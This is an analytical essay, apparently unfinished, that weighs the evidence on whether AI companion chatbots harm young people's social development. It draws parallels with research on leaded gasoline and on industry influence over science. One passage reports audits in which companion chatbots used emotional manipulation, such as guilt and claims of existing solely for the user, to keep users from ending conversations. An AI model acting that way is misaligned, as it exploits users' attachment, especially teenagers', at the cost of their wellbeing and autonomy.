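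The numerator is 15.68. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points, *n* is 15.68 / 0.04, or about 390 people per group. For an effect of 0.1, it is 15.68 / 0.01, or about 1,570. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. With 77 drivers who used leaded gasoline and 36 who did not, the 1926 study could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations or larger. Needleman's groups were small too, but he compared only the two ends of the range, which made any difference easier to see.

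An effect that is small on average can matter a great deal. Suppose that some ability follows a bell curve and that people in the lowest 5% have serious difficulty. The cutoff for that group is 1.645 standard deviations below the average, or about 75 on an IQ test. If the average falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the cutoff is only 1.445 below the new average, and about 7.4% of people are below it. In a population of a million, that is roughly 24,000 more people with serious difficulty.

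The same could happen with AI companions. More than a million American children aged 9 to 17 confide in chatbots daily. If this lowered their social skills by 0.2 standard deviations, about 24,000 more of them would fall below the level that now marks the bottom 5%. This calculation assumes that every child is affected equally, which may be wrong. If chatbots instead lowered the skills of one child in 20 by two standard deviations and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers could easily miss this if they looked only at averages, so they should also look at the children who are doing worst.

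### The falling official level

As evidence accumulated, American health officials lowered the blood level at which they considered a child's exposure a problem. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead research, describes how this fed on itself: screening showed that more children were at risk, which led researchers to study them more closely. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, list the official levels:

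| Year | Micrograms per deciliter |
|---|---|
| 1960 | 60 |
| 1970 | 40 |
| 1975 | 30 |
| 1985 | 25 |
| 1991 | 10 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2021 | 3.5 |

The blood lead reference value for children was still 3.5 micrograms per deciliter in September 2026, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which says that no safe level in children has been identified. The value's meaning changed in 2012, and it now marks the 2.5% of young children with the most lead in their blood. The CDC warns that it is not a toxicity threshold. A ranking only compares children with one another. In the late 1970s, when the average for young children was 15.2, the same method would not have flagged a child at 14, four times today's value.

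### What is harder with chatbots, and what is easier

No blood test can measure a child's exposure to an AI companion, and unlike lead, which builds up in baby teeth, that exposure leaves no physical record. Hours of use are a poor substitute, because an hour of practicing Spanish with one differs from an hour of being told that nobody else understands you. Researchers who ask teenagers what they did with chatbots two years ago will get rough answers, and such errors usually make a real effect look smaller.

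AI companions also change. Tetraethyl lead was the same substance in 1925 and 1975, so an old study could still be informative. Companies replace their chatbots' underlying models every few months and can change a companion's memory or personality overnight. A chatbot may no longer exist by the time researchers finish a two-year study of it. Researchers could partly get around this by studying features that persist, such as memory or expressions of affection, rather than particular products.

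The greatest difficulty may be that teenagers choose how much to use a companion, whereas children had no choice about breathing lead. Lonely teenagers may choose to use a companion more, so a survey might find that heavy users are lonelier even if the chatbot has no effect, or even if it helps. This is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. It was less of a worry with lead, since a low IQ doesn't raise the level of lead in a child's teeth, except perhaps when a child with developmental delays keeps putting dusty things in their mouth for longer. Following the same teenagers over time helps, but a teenager who is about to become lonely may start using a companion first, which would make the companion look like the cause.

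In other ways chatbots are much easier to study. A company's logs can show every message, with the time and the version of the model that answered it. Researchers studying lead exposure never had so complete a record. But the logs cover only what happens in the app, so they can show that a child talked to a chatbot until 2 a.m. but not whether the child ate lunch alone the next day. Researchers would need to link the logs, with consent, to surveys or school records, and protect what children wrote in confidence.

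Companies can also assign features at random instead of comparing users who chose them with users who didn't. For example, a company introducing long-term memory could give it to a random half of its users now and to the other half a year later. If the first half then saw less of their friends than the second half did, earlier loneliness couldn't explain the difference, because chance decided who got the feature. Nobody could have randomly exposed children to lead, a known poison. Some would object to this experiment too, but delaying a new feature is easier to defend. Detecting a small effect requires 1,570 people per group, which is few for a service with millions of users.

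Such an experiment would measure only the effect of memory, not of having a companion. Teenagers who wanted memory could switch to another app. If half of the comparison group did so, the measured difference would be about half the true one, and the study would need four times as many people to detect it. A company would also have to run the experiment for a year or more and measure friendships as well as time spent in the app.

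### What a finding of no effect is worth

Suppose researchers assign 100 teenagers to use an AI companion and 100 to do without, and find no significant difference in loneliness. How much should that result raise our confidence that companions are safe?

Suppose that before the study someone thought it equally likely that companions have no effect on loneliness and that they raise it by 0.2 standard deviations. The study has a 95% chance of finding nothing significant if there is no effect, and because it is so small, about a 71% chance even if the effect exists and has already reached full strength. A null result should therefore raise the person's confidence that companions have no effect only from 50% to about 57%. With 390 teenagers in each group, a null result would justify about 83% confidence.

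That is the favorable case, because it assumes that the harm appears at once. If loneliness built up steadily over two years, it would rise by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation during a four-week study. The study would find no effect about 95% of the time whether or not companions were harmful, so the person should stay at 50%. Adding more teenagers would hardly help, so the study would need to run longer.

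A null result is more useful when researchers report the largest harm it rules out. With 100 people in each group, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true increase in loneliness of up to about 0.28 standard deviations. By the same reasoning as before, an increase of 0.28 would put about 36,000 more people per million beyond the worst-5% line. With 5,000 people in each group followed for two years, a difference of zero would rule out increases above about 0.04 standard deviations, which would be good evidence that any average harm over those two years was small.

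## What studies show about young people and AI companions

The main trials of chatbots and loneliness have lasted between one and six weeks, well short of two years, and had far fewer than 5,000 people per group. The largest enrolled only adults. Most studies of teenagers are surveys, which can't separate cause from effect. Anyone judging the risk to a 14-year-old therefore has to combine trials of adults with these surveys.

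### Trials lasting a few weeks

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the last day.

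With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect within three weeks but provides little evidence about a small one. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. But the trial didn't assign participants to see it that way, and general enthusiasm for the chatbot could explain both answers.

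In a larger trial, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). People who chatted longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers accounted for how each person had started out.

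This link is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices and to discuss a certain kind of topic, but participants decided how long to chat. Someone having a bad month might well have talked to ChatGPT more. The range of use was also narrow, with an average of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of about 28. And since everyone used a chatbot, the trial couldn't show whether using one at all makes people lonelier.

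The results of the random assignment are unclear. After adjusting for minutes of use, Fang and colleagues reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But assignment to voice also led people to chat for longer, and adjusting for minutes that the assignment itself changed can create a difference or hide one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, another abstract of the same trial, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

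*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial, which came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults whose demographics matched the census, and each talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the chatbot warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a set amount of a pattern in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They also randomly assigned whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

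Warm chatbots had no discernible effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, or on social health, which combined loneliness and social ties. Because the trial was large, this null result is much stronger evidence than the one from the Replika trial. Based on the confidence intervals, any average harm from warmth was probably smaller than about 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.02 for social health. Memory made no difference to either measure.

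But this trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it did not test the effect of either against having no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to a chatbot only once, but they did not assign people at random between the two studies. Those who discussed personal matters for a month were no better or worse off emotionally than those who had talked once, while those who discussed politics did slightly better. Within the main trial, which assigned topics at random, personal conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than political ones. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could spend better, rather than harm them directly.

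### Design and emotional reliance

The British trial gives stronger evidence that a chatbot's design can make people more attached to it. On scales from 0 to 100, users of warm chatbots were about six points sadder when conversations ended than users of cold ones, and they wanted AI companionship in the future about six points more. But the appeal of warmth faded with use. People rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, and only four points more engaging by the twentieth.

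In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from research on addiction. The researchers estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who get a warm chatbot and also discuss personal matters with it. They inferred the pattern from a few weeks of ratings, so it is at most an early sign of emotional reliance.

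Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, because people found the warmest chatbots off-putting. The researchers also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the default style of the model used in the study to the level at which attachment peaked. A company that tunes its chatbot to please users in short tests could unintentionally end up near that peak.

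Children seem to like warmth in a chatbot too. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 and their parents two short chatbot conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings. Among the children who expressed a preference, 67% chose the warm chatbot, 14% chose the plainer one and 19% liked both equally. Parents were twice as likely as children to choose the plainer one.

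The children rated the warm chatbot as more humanlike and trustworthy, and felt closer to it. Its average rating for helpfulness was also 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale. That gap was not statistically significant, but it was wider than the significant gap for trust, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the children found both chatbots equally helpful is doubtful. The plainer chatbot also wrote stiffly, so some children may have been reacting to its prose rather than to its honesty about being a machine. The children read conversations that somebody else had supposedly had, so the experiment shows what appeals to them rather than what happens when they use a chatbot.

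Children who preferred the warm chatbot had worse family relationships (by about 0.5 standard deviations), according to their parents, and more anxiety (by about 0.6) than those who preferred the plainer one. This gives some reason to worry that the most vulnerable children are the most drawn to AI companions. It also makes reverse causation more likely in surveys of chatbot use, since children who are already struggling may use chatbots more.

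Some companions also discourage users from ending conversations. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews an audit of five major companion platforms. On all five, chatbots used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, and one told the user that it existed solely for them. In an experiment with members of the general public, such messages kept people chatting for longer. De Freitas suggests that they work by making users feel responsible for the chatbot, and that teenagers may be especially susceptible because their sensitivity to others develops faster than their self-control. This practice is objectionable even without proof of long-term harm, because companies have little legitimate reason to make teenagers feel guilty for ending a chat.

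Attachment can also cause distress when a company changes its product. According to De Freitas, users grieved on Reddit after Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, and their posts showed more sadness and signs of poor mental health. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. The timing of the update makes it unlikely that unhappy users were just posting more, so this is fairly good evidence of harm, though the harm was abrupt and affected people who were already attached.

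### Following people for a year

Detecting slow harms requires longer studies, and so far these have only observed people rather than assigning them to use a chatbot. Researchers usually survey the same people several times, then test whether chatbot use predicts later changes in loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later changes in chatbot use. If only one prediction holds, that suggests which came first.

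Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part, with an average age of 40, and 979 completed all four surveys. People who felt more isolated used chatbots for social purposes more often four months later, and those who increased such use then felt even more isolated.

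The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is more secure than the finding that chatbots make them lonelier. The second finding came from a single question about emotional isolation, according to the abstract of *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

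*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focused on committed users, surveying 1,182 adults who used Character.AI and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year on. But people who used it heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and those using it heavily at the end had slightly lower well-being than expected from their first answers. This indirect link through sustained use was only about 0.03 standard deviations.

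The researchers attribute the link mainly to users spending less time with other people in person, but their estimates don't support this as strongly. For intensity of use, the part of the link explained by time with others was about 0.02 standard deviations, and the remaining part was 0.06. The remaining part was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero. The researchers also asked about time with others only in the second survey, so a user who saw few friends then may have seen just as few a year earlier.

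Almost two-thirds of participants were missing from the second survey, and those who had used Character.AI most intensively were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they could only use what they had measured. The study would understate the harm if some heavy users left because their lives were going badly, and overstate it if some left because they had made friends and lost interest.

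Only one of these cohort studies followed adolescents, and it is the least useful for judging today's companions. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, whose average age was 13, in spring and autumn 2022. Students with more anxiety and depression at the start were more likely to become dependent on AI, but dependence on AI did not predict later anxiety or depression. The researchers concluded that excessive panic was unnecessary. But the study lasted only about half a year, ended before ChatGPT came out, and counted any kind of AI, including voice assistants that answer simple questions. It supports the idea that distressed teenagers seek out AI, and offers little reassurance about chatbots that remember what a child confides in them.

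### Surveys, posts and chat logs

The Ontario survey, with nearly 40,000 students, is the largest of these studies of young people. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that 57.7% of students who had asked a chatbot for emotional support met the criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. Those who had asked for support were also lonelier and felt they mattered less to other people.

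The first group's rate was almost twice the second's. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, the sense of mattering and use of AI for schoolwork, the first group's rate was only 26% higher. Most of the gap therefore reflects other differences between the groups, although the adjustment could go too far. If chatbots make students lonely, and loneliness then causes emotional problems, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the harm the researchers are looking for. A single survey can't show whether this is happening. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, advises treating this use of AI as a possible sign that a young person needs more human support, which is sensible whatever the cause.

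Reddit posts describe users' experiences in more detail but provide less evidence of how common they are. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared posts by companion users with posts by three other groups. Companion users' expressions of loneliness rose by 63% to 106%, depending on the comparison group. The absolute increase could be small if few posts mentioned loneliness to begin with, and people may start using a companion just as their lives get harder.

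The analysis of posts about teenagers' relationships with companions, described earlier, has a similar limit. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress or overuse, and told the software that extracted quotations to prioritize signs of dependence. They found teenagers who described losing sleep, schoolwork or friendships to a companion, so such cases probably exist. But because the researchers were looking for these cases, we can't tell from their data how common the cases are among users. They also used a program to guess which posters were teenagers. Those it labeled as teenagers usually were, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers.

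Chat logs don't depend on what people choose to post. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. At least one behavior associated with emotional overreliance, such as depending on the chatbot to calm down, appeared in 63.2% of conversations, though in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 10.5% of conversations, or about 12. Most conversations with these behaviors showed no sign of harm, though the text wouldn't reveal a lapsed friendship. Half of the people whose logs had usable dates had histories covering only a couple of hours.

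Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could recognize these behaviors, and at least one model could detect 12 of the 14 kinds satisfactorily. A company could therefore look for emotional reliance among its own users, and OpenAI has already done something similar. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a newsletter article, describes how Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI ran automated classifiers over many real ChatGPT conversations to find signs of loneliness, dependence and similar states. Earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues review found that emotional conversations are uncommon overall but concentrated among a few users, so an average could hide those users' troubles.

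### Benefits, and compared with what

The best-supported benefit is short-term relief from loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) showed that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did, while watching YouTube videos did not help. In a week-long study, most of the improvement came on the first day. De Freitas, one of the researchers, describes the benefit as temporary relief that does not build up from one conversation to the next.

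As with leaded gasoline, the size of the benefit depends on the alternative. In another trial that De Freitas reviews, people texted every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, and texting with the human reduced loneliness more. The people in the human group had met briefly first, which may have helped. A companion therefore seems to reduce loneliness more than watching videos does, but less than talking to a friend or even a stranger. This matters for rules about children because a 14-year-old who loses access to a chatbot might call a classmate or might watch videos.

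A six-week study of college students found longer-lasting effects. De Freitas reports that students given a companion app designed for wellness became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it. The app's purpose may explain much of this, since a company that earns money from long conversations has less reason to encourage its users to spend time with other people.

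The most striking claim is that companions prevent suicides. In a 2024 survey of student Replika users by Maples and colleagues, 3% credited the app with this kind of help. Their answers deserve some weight, because people often know what helped them through a crisis. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of them would have recovered without the app. It also left out anyone who had quit the app or for whom it had made matters worse. If companions prevent some suicides and contribute to others, a survey of current users would mostly find the people they helped.

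Chatbots built to treat distress have a better record. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which pooled studies of adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots helped overall. Chatbots that choose their replies from a prepared set were the most reliable. Those that generate new text, as ChatGPT and Character.AI do, showed promise but gave less consistent results, and their long-term effects still need study. Evidence about a program that leads a teenager through set exercises shouldn't count as evidence about a romantic AI companion.

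For some young people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. The Washington Times cites figures showing that four in ten teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. According to Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026), about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed them with generative AI, and those who faced barriers to care were the most likely to do so. These figures establish a need but not that chatbots met it. Still, they show that a ban could do some harm, partly to children with few other options.

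### How strong the evidence is

| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a companion eases loneliness for a while | Experiments lasting up to a week (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*) | Shown |
| A warmer style makes adults more attached | Four-week randomized trial (Kirk and colleagues) | Shown |
| A warmer style does not noticeably change adults' average well-being within a month | The same trial | Shown |
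| Young people who seek emotional support from AI are more troubled than others | Survey of 39,761 students (University of Ottawa) | Shown |
| Distress leads people to use AI more | Two cohort studies, one of them with adolescents in 2022 (Huang and colleagues) | Suggested |
| Regular use makes adults lonelier or less happy over a year | Two cohort studies with small or mixed results (Zhang and colleagues; Hedrih) | Weakly suggested |
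| A warmer style makes children more attached | Experiment with written conversations (Kim and colleagues) | Weakly suggested |
| Companions change how children develop over several years | None | Untested |

Reviewers of this research reach similar conclusions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes evidence from studies that follow adolescents over time as especially limited. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* regards dependence and the displacement of other people as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across a whole population. Experts also have concerns that go beyond what the data show. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports that researchers writing in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health see potential benefits for teenagers' emotional development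 but worry that chatbots could disturb how they learn to handle relationships.

The worry that a child will never learn how to make up after an argument is the hardest to test with adults. A 35-year-old learned this long ago, and a chatbot is unlikely to undo it in a four-week trial. A null result in adults is therefore weak evidence of safety for children, even when the trial is large and well run. Most of the trials also asked people to chat for only five or ten minutes a day, while the children who cause most concern may talk for hours.

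The other obstacle is that no child has yet grown up with these chatbots. Critics therefore could not prove slow harm to children today, nor could companies prove that years of use are safe for them.

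## Who pays for the evidence

Somebody has to pay for the longer studies that could settle the question. Companies have the money, the users and the chat logs, but under a proof-of-harm rule they have as little reason to look for slow harm as the Ethyl Corporation had. They still run some studies of harm to improve a product or avoid a scandal, but they choose which ones to publish.

Selective publication can mislead people even when every published study is honest. Suppose a chatbot raises loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, and its maker runs five trials with 100 people in each group. Three find no significant effect, about as expected for trials this small, and two find a significant increase. A reader who initially thought this effect and no effect were equally likely would, after seeing all five results, put the chance of no effect at about 2%. If the company published only the three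 null results, the same reader would put it at about 71%.

Companies can also influence research by choosing which scientists to fund, designing studies that are unlikely to find harm, and limiting outsiders' access to data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of these methods involve no fraud, so looking for dishonest scientists would miss most of the problem.

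### One laboratory for lead

According to Nriagu, the lead industry built and equipped Robert Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati and financed most of his research. It also paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He was open about the funding. In 1966 he told the Senate that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the companies that made and distributed lead additives.

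Kitman (2000) writes in *The Secret History of Lead* that the makers controlled this research for more than four decades and that it invariably favored them. "Invariably" is too strong, because Kehoe published the measurements showing that lead kept building up in his volunteers, and critics later used them against him.

The money probably did more to determine which questions scientists asked. Kovarik notes that until the 1970s nearly all research on lead poisoning concerned adults and aimed to prevent illness at work. Kehoe could be right about healthy workers without having useful evidence about young children. In 1943, the neurologist Randolph Byers found behavior problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Industry officials then offered him research money. He refused, they threatened to sue, and the work stopped.

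At the 1966 hearing, Patterson objected to health agencies deciding jointly with the lead industry whether lead endangered the public. He called this "a direct abrogation and violation" of the agencies' duties. In his view, the companies gathered observations to defend a product, and the agencies then treated the result as science. Agencies have good reason to listen to manufacturers, who often know their products best, but they can do so without sharing the decision.

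*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), while preparing to regulate leaded gasoline, asked the National Research Council for an independent assessment. Several panel members and contributors turned out to have ties to the oil and lead additive industries, so the EPA did not base its health assessment on the council's 1972 report. The lead industry cited the report in its publicity anyway.

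Patterson lost research funding after he spoke out. Kovarik adds that members of Caltech's board of visitors who worked for the oil industry pressed Patterson's dean to dismiss him. Patterson kept his job and found other supporters.

### The case against Needleman

Needleman published his study of baby teeth in 1979, and about six months later a lead industry organization began asking for his data. He had shared the data with other scientists but refused the organization because he expected its staff to distort them. His suspicion was understandable, but his critics had a fair complaint, because opponents ought to be able to check a study that may lead to regulation.

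In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, Needleman (1992) gives his own account of what followed. The EPA's scientific advisers reviewed the industry's criticisms in the 1980s and accepted his main findings after he and the agency had reanalyzed the data. In 1990, when the federal government was suing three companies over lead pollution in Utah, two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, examined his printouts for two days as witnesses for the defense. After the case settled, they accused him of unscientific conduct. The lawyer who sent their complaint to the National Institutes of Health worked at a firm that had earlier represented the Ethyl Corporation and DuPont. Ernhart had also received research money from the lead industry.

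As Needleman understood the charges, he had chosen the children in a biased way, controlled poorly for other influences, and run so many tests that some were bound to succeed by chance. He thought these were ordinary disagreements about method, which scientists usually argue out in journals. His university's first panel found no fraud but could not rule out misrepresentation. Needleman then demanded an open hearing, and nearly 400 scientists signed a petition in support. At the hearing, Scarr agreed that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. The hearing board unanimously cleared him of misconduct in May 1992. The federal Office of Research Integrity accepted the university's finding, according to its *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995).

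The outcome only partly vindicated Needleman, because his critics had been right about some things. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, reported that the federal office also found that he had misdescribed his methods and published graphs that misplotted the results. The office told him to correct the errors in the journals. The errors did little to weaken the case against lead, because more than a dozen other studies had found similar harm by then.

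The dispute still took up years of Needleman's time. In Goodman's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, he recalled having "no original ideas" while the case was pending. Even a failed accusation can therefore delay research, and younger scientists with less secure jobs may avoid the subject.

Rules against conflicts of interest can also serve this purpose. *The Case of Deborah Rice* (Needleman, 2008) describes how a chemical industry group complained in 2007 about Rice, who had chaired an EPA review panel on a flame retardant. She had told Maine's legislature that the chemical was dangerous and that the state should phase it out. The EPA removed her and deleted her comments from the report. Needleman was her friend and is hardly neutral, but he is right that a scientist who has reached a conclusion from evidence differs from one paid by a party to the dispute.

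### How much funding changes results

Drug trials are the best place to measure the effect of industry funding, because there are thousands of them and most name their funders. The standard review is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues last updated in 2017. It pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

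| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favored the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favored the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favored the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agreed with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.34 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies reached favorable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. The reviewers therefore concluded that the usual checks for bias could not explain the gap.

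Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for large trials of drugs that already look promising. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or measure only what the drug is likely to improve, and a well-run trial designed this way would pass the usual checks. The estimate for harms, which matters most for AI companions, came from only four papers and is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

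Newer evidence points the same way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 influential trials with industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary trials, because journals and readers may prefer successful drugs. The comparison also leaves out trials with no industry funding.

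Drug makers already have to prove that their products are safe. Putting the burden of proof on sellers gives them a reason to produce evidence, but they will want that evidence to be favorable. A similar rule for AI companions would need independent checks on the studies. Without them, the rule could fill the gap in research with studies biased in the product's favor.

### Meta's research on its own users

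In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents revealed in lawsuits recorded that people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the findings.

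Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had dropped the study because its methods were flawed, TechSpot reported. The objection is reasonable, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Meta's staff had raised a similar point internally, blaming the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. But if Meta wanted the answer, it could have run a better study. The study also covered Facebook users in general, so it is weak evidence about teenagers.

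Plaintiffs also accuse Meta of choosing a convenient definition of harm. According to The Markup (2026), they claim that Meta's researchers found "severe" problematic use among 3.1% of Facebook users and "mild" problematic use among 55%. Meta published only the 3.1%, calling it an upper bound on problematic use. Whether this was misleading depends on what the "mild" category included, since many people who sometimes scroll for too long would not call that a problem. Still, Kehoe did much the same when he counted only acute illness as lead poisoning. If Meta had published both figures with their definitions, readers could have judged for themselves.

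A company can also apply different standards of proof to benefits and harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. Meta also took part in research on the 2020 election, in which people who left Facebook were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. Correcting for the number of tests raised the chance of a false alarm from 1.5% to 7.6%, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the 10% standard. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but companies should do it for benefits too.

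The research most relevant to minors came up in a California trial in August 2026. Kerr (2026), in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, reported that lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of hiding internal research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reported that one company document described teenagers as "hooked." Eight days later, PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states and to add child-safety measures. The settlement ended the trial without a verdict on whether Meta had hidden anything. Lawyers also choose the most damaging phrases from millions of pages, and an employee's use of "hooked" is not a research finding.

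Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes other documents, in which Meta set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to declining mental health. Meta is entitled to dispute Haidt's claims, as many scientists do. But studying teenagers' health would have been a better way to answer him, and according to the same documents, Meta rebuffed its own staff's efforts to do so.

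### Scientists with ties to the companies

Research by university scientists is not always independent either. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% showed any tie in the published text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's competing-interest rules covered.

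Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, and a tenth of the authors received 79% of the support, measured in years. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had ties. About a third of the academic editors had them, as did about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named. The researchers estimate that at most one article in five had no author, editor or reviewer with ties.

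A tie does not necessarily mean bias, and this definition is broad enough to include a scientist who once co-wrote an article on another subject with a Microsoft employee. The best evidence that ties matter comes from the choice of topics. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users' behavior, and rare in research on how platforms work. But ties were about as common in mental health research as they were overall, so the study gives no sign that companies steered scientists toward or away from that subject.

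Companies can also affect a study by changing the product during it. A Meta-funded study compared Facebook's usual news feed with a simple chronological one around the 2020 election. University College Dublin reports that for much of that time Facebook was using a temporary algorithm that cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, and that the published article did not make this clear. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, the original researchers conceded that their results "might have been different" under other algorithm changes but maintained that they still held. A company that updates its chatbot during a year-long trial could cause the same problem, even unintentionally, so researchers need a record of every change.

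### Company help in companion research

OpenAI has the clearest role in research on AI companions so far. Its staff worked on the MIT trial, and its own researchers analyzed real ChatGPT conversations on a scale outsiders could hardly have matched. Nguyen and colleagues had no company logs, so they had to rely on donated conversations.

The MIT trial linked heavier use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence, so OpenAI's involvement did not prevent unwelcome findings. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, which suits a chatbot company. But it would be unfair to blame OpenAI's money for that, because the British trial, which a government institute helped to run, had no randomly assigned group of that kind either.

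Outsiders cannot know how many other studies the companies have run. Publishing the MIT trial deserves credit, but one published study cannot show that OpenAI publishes whatever it finds.

### Ways to get better evidence

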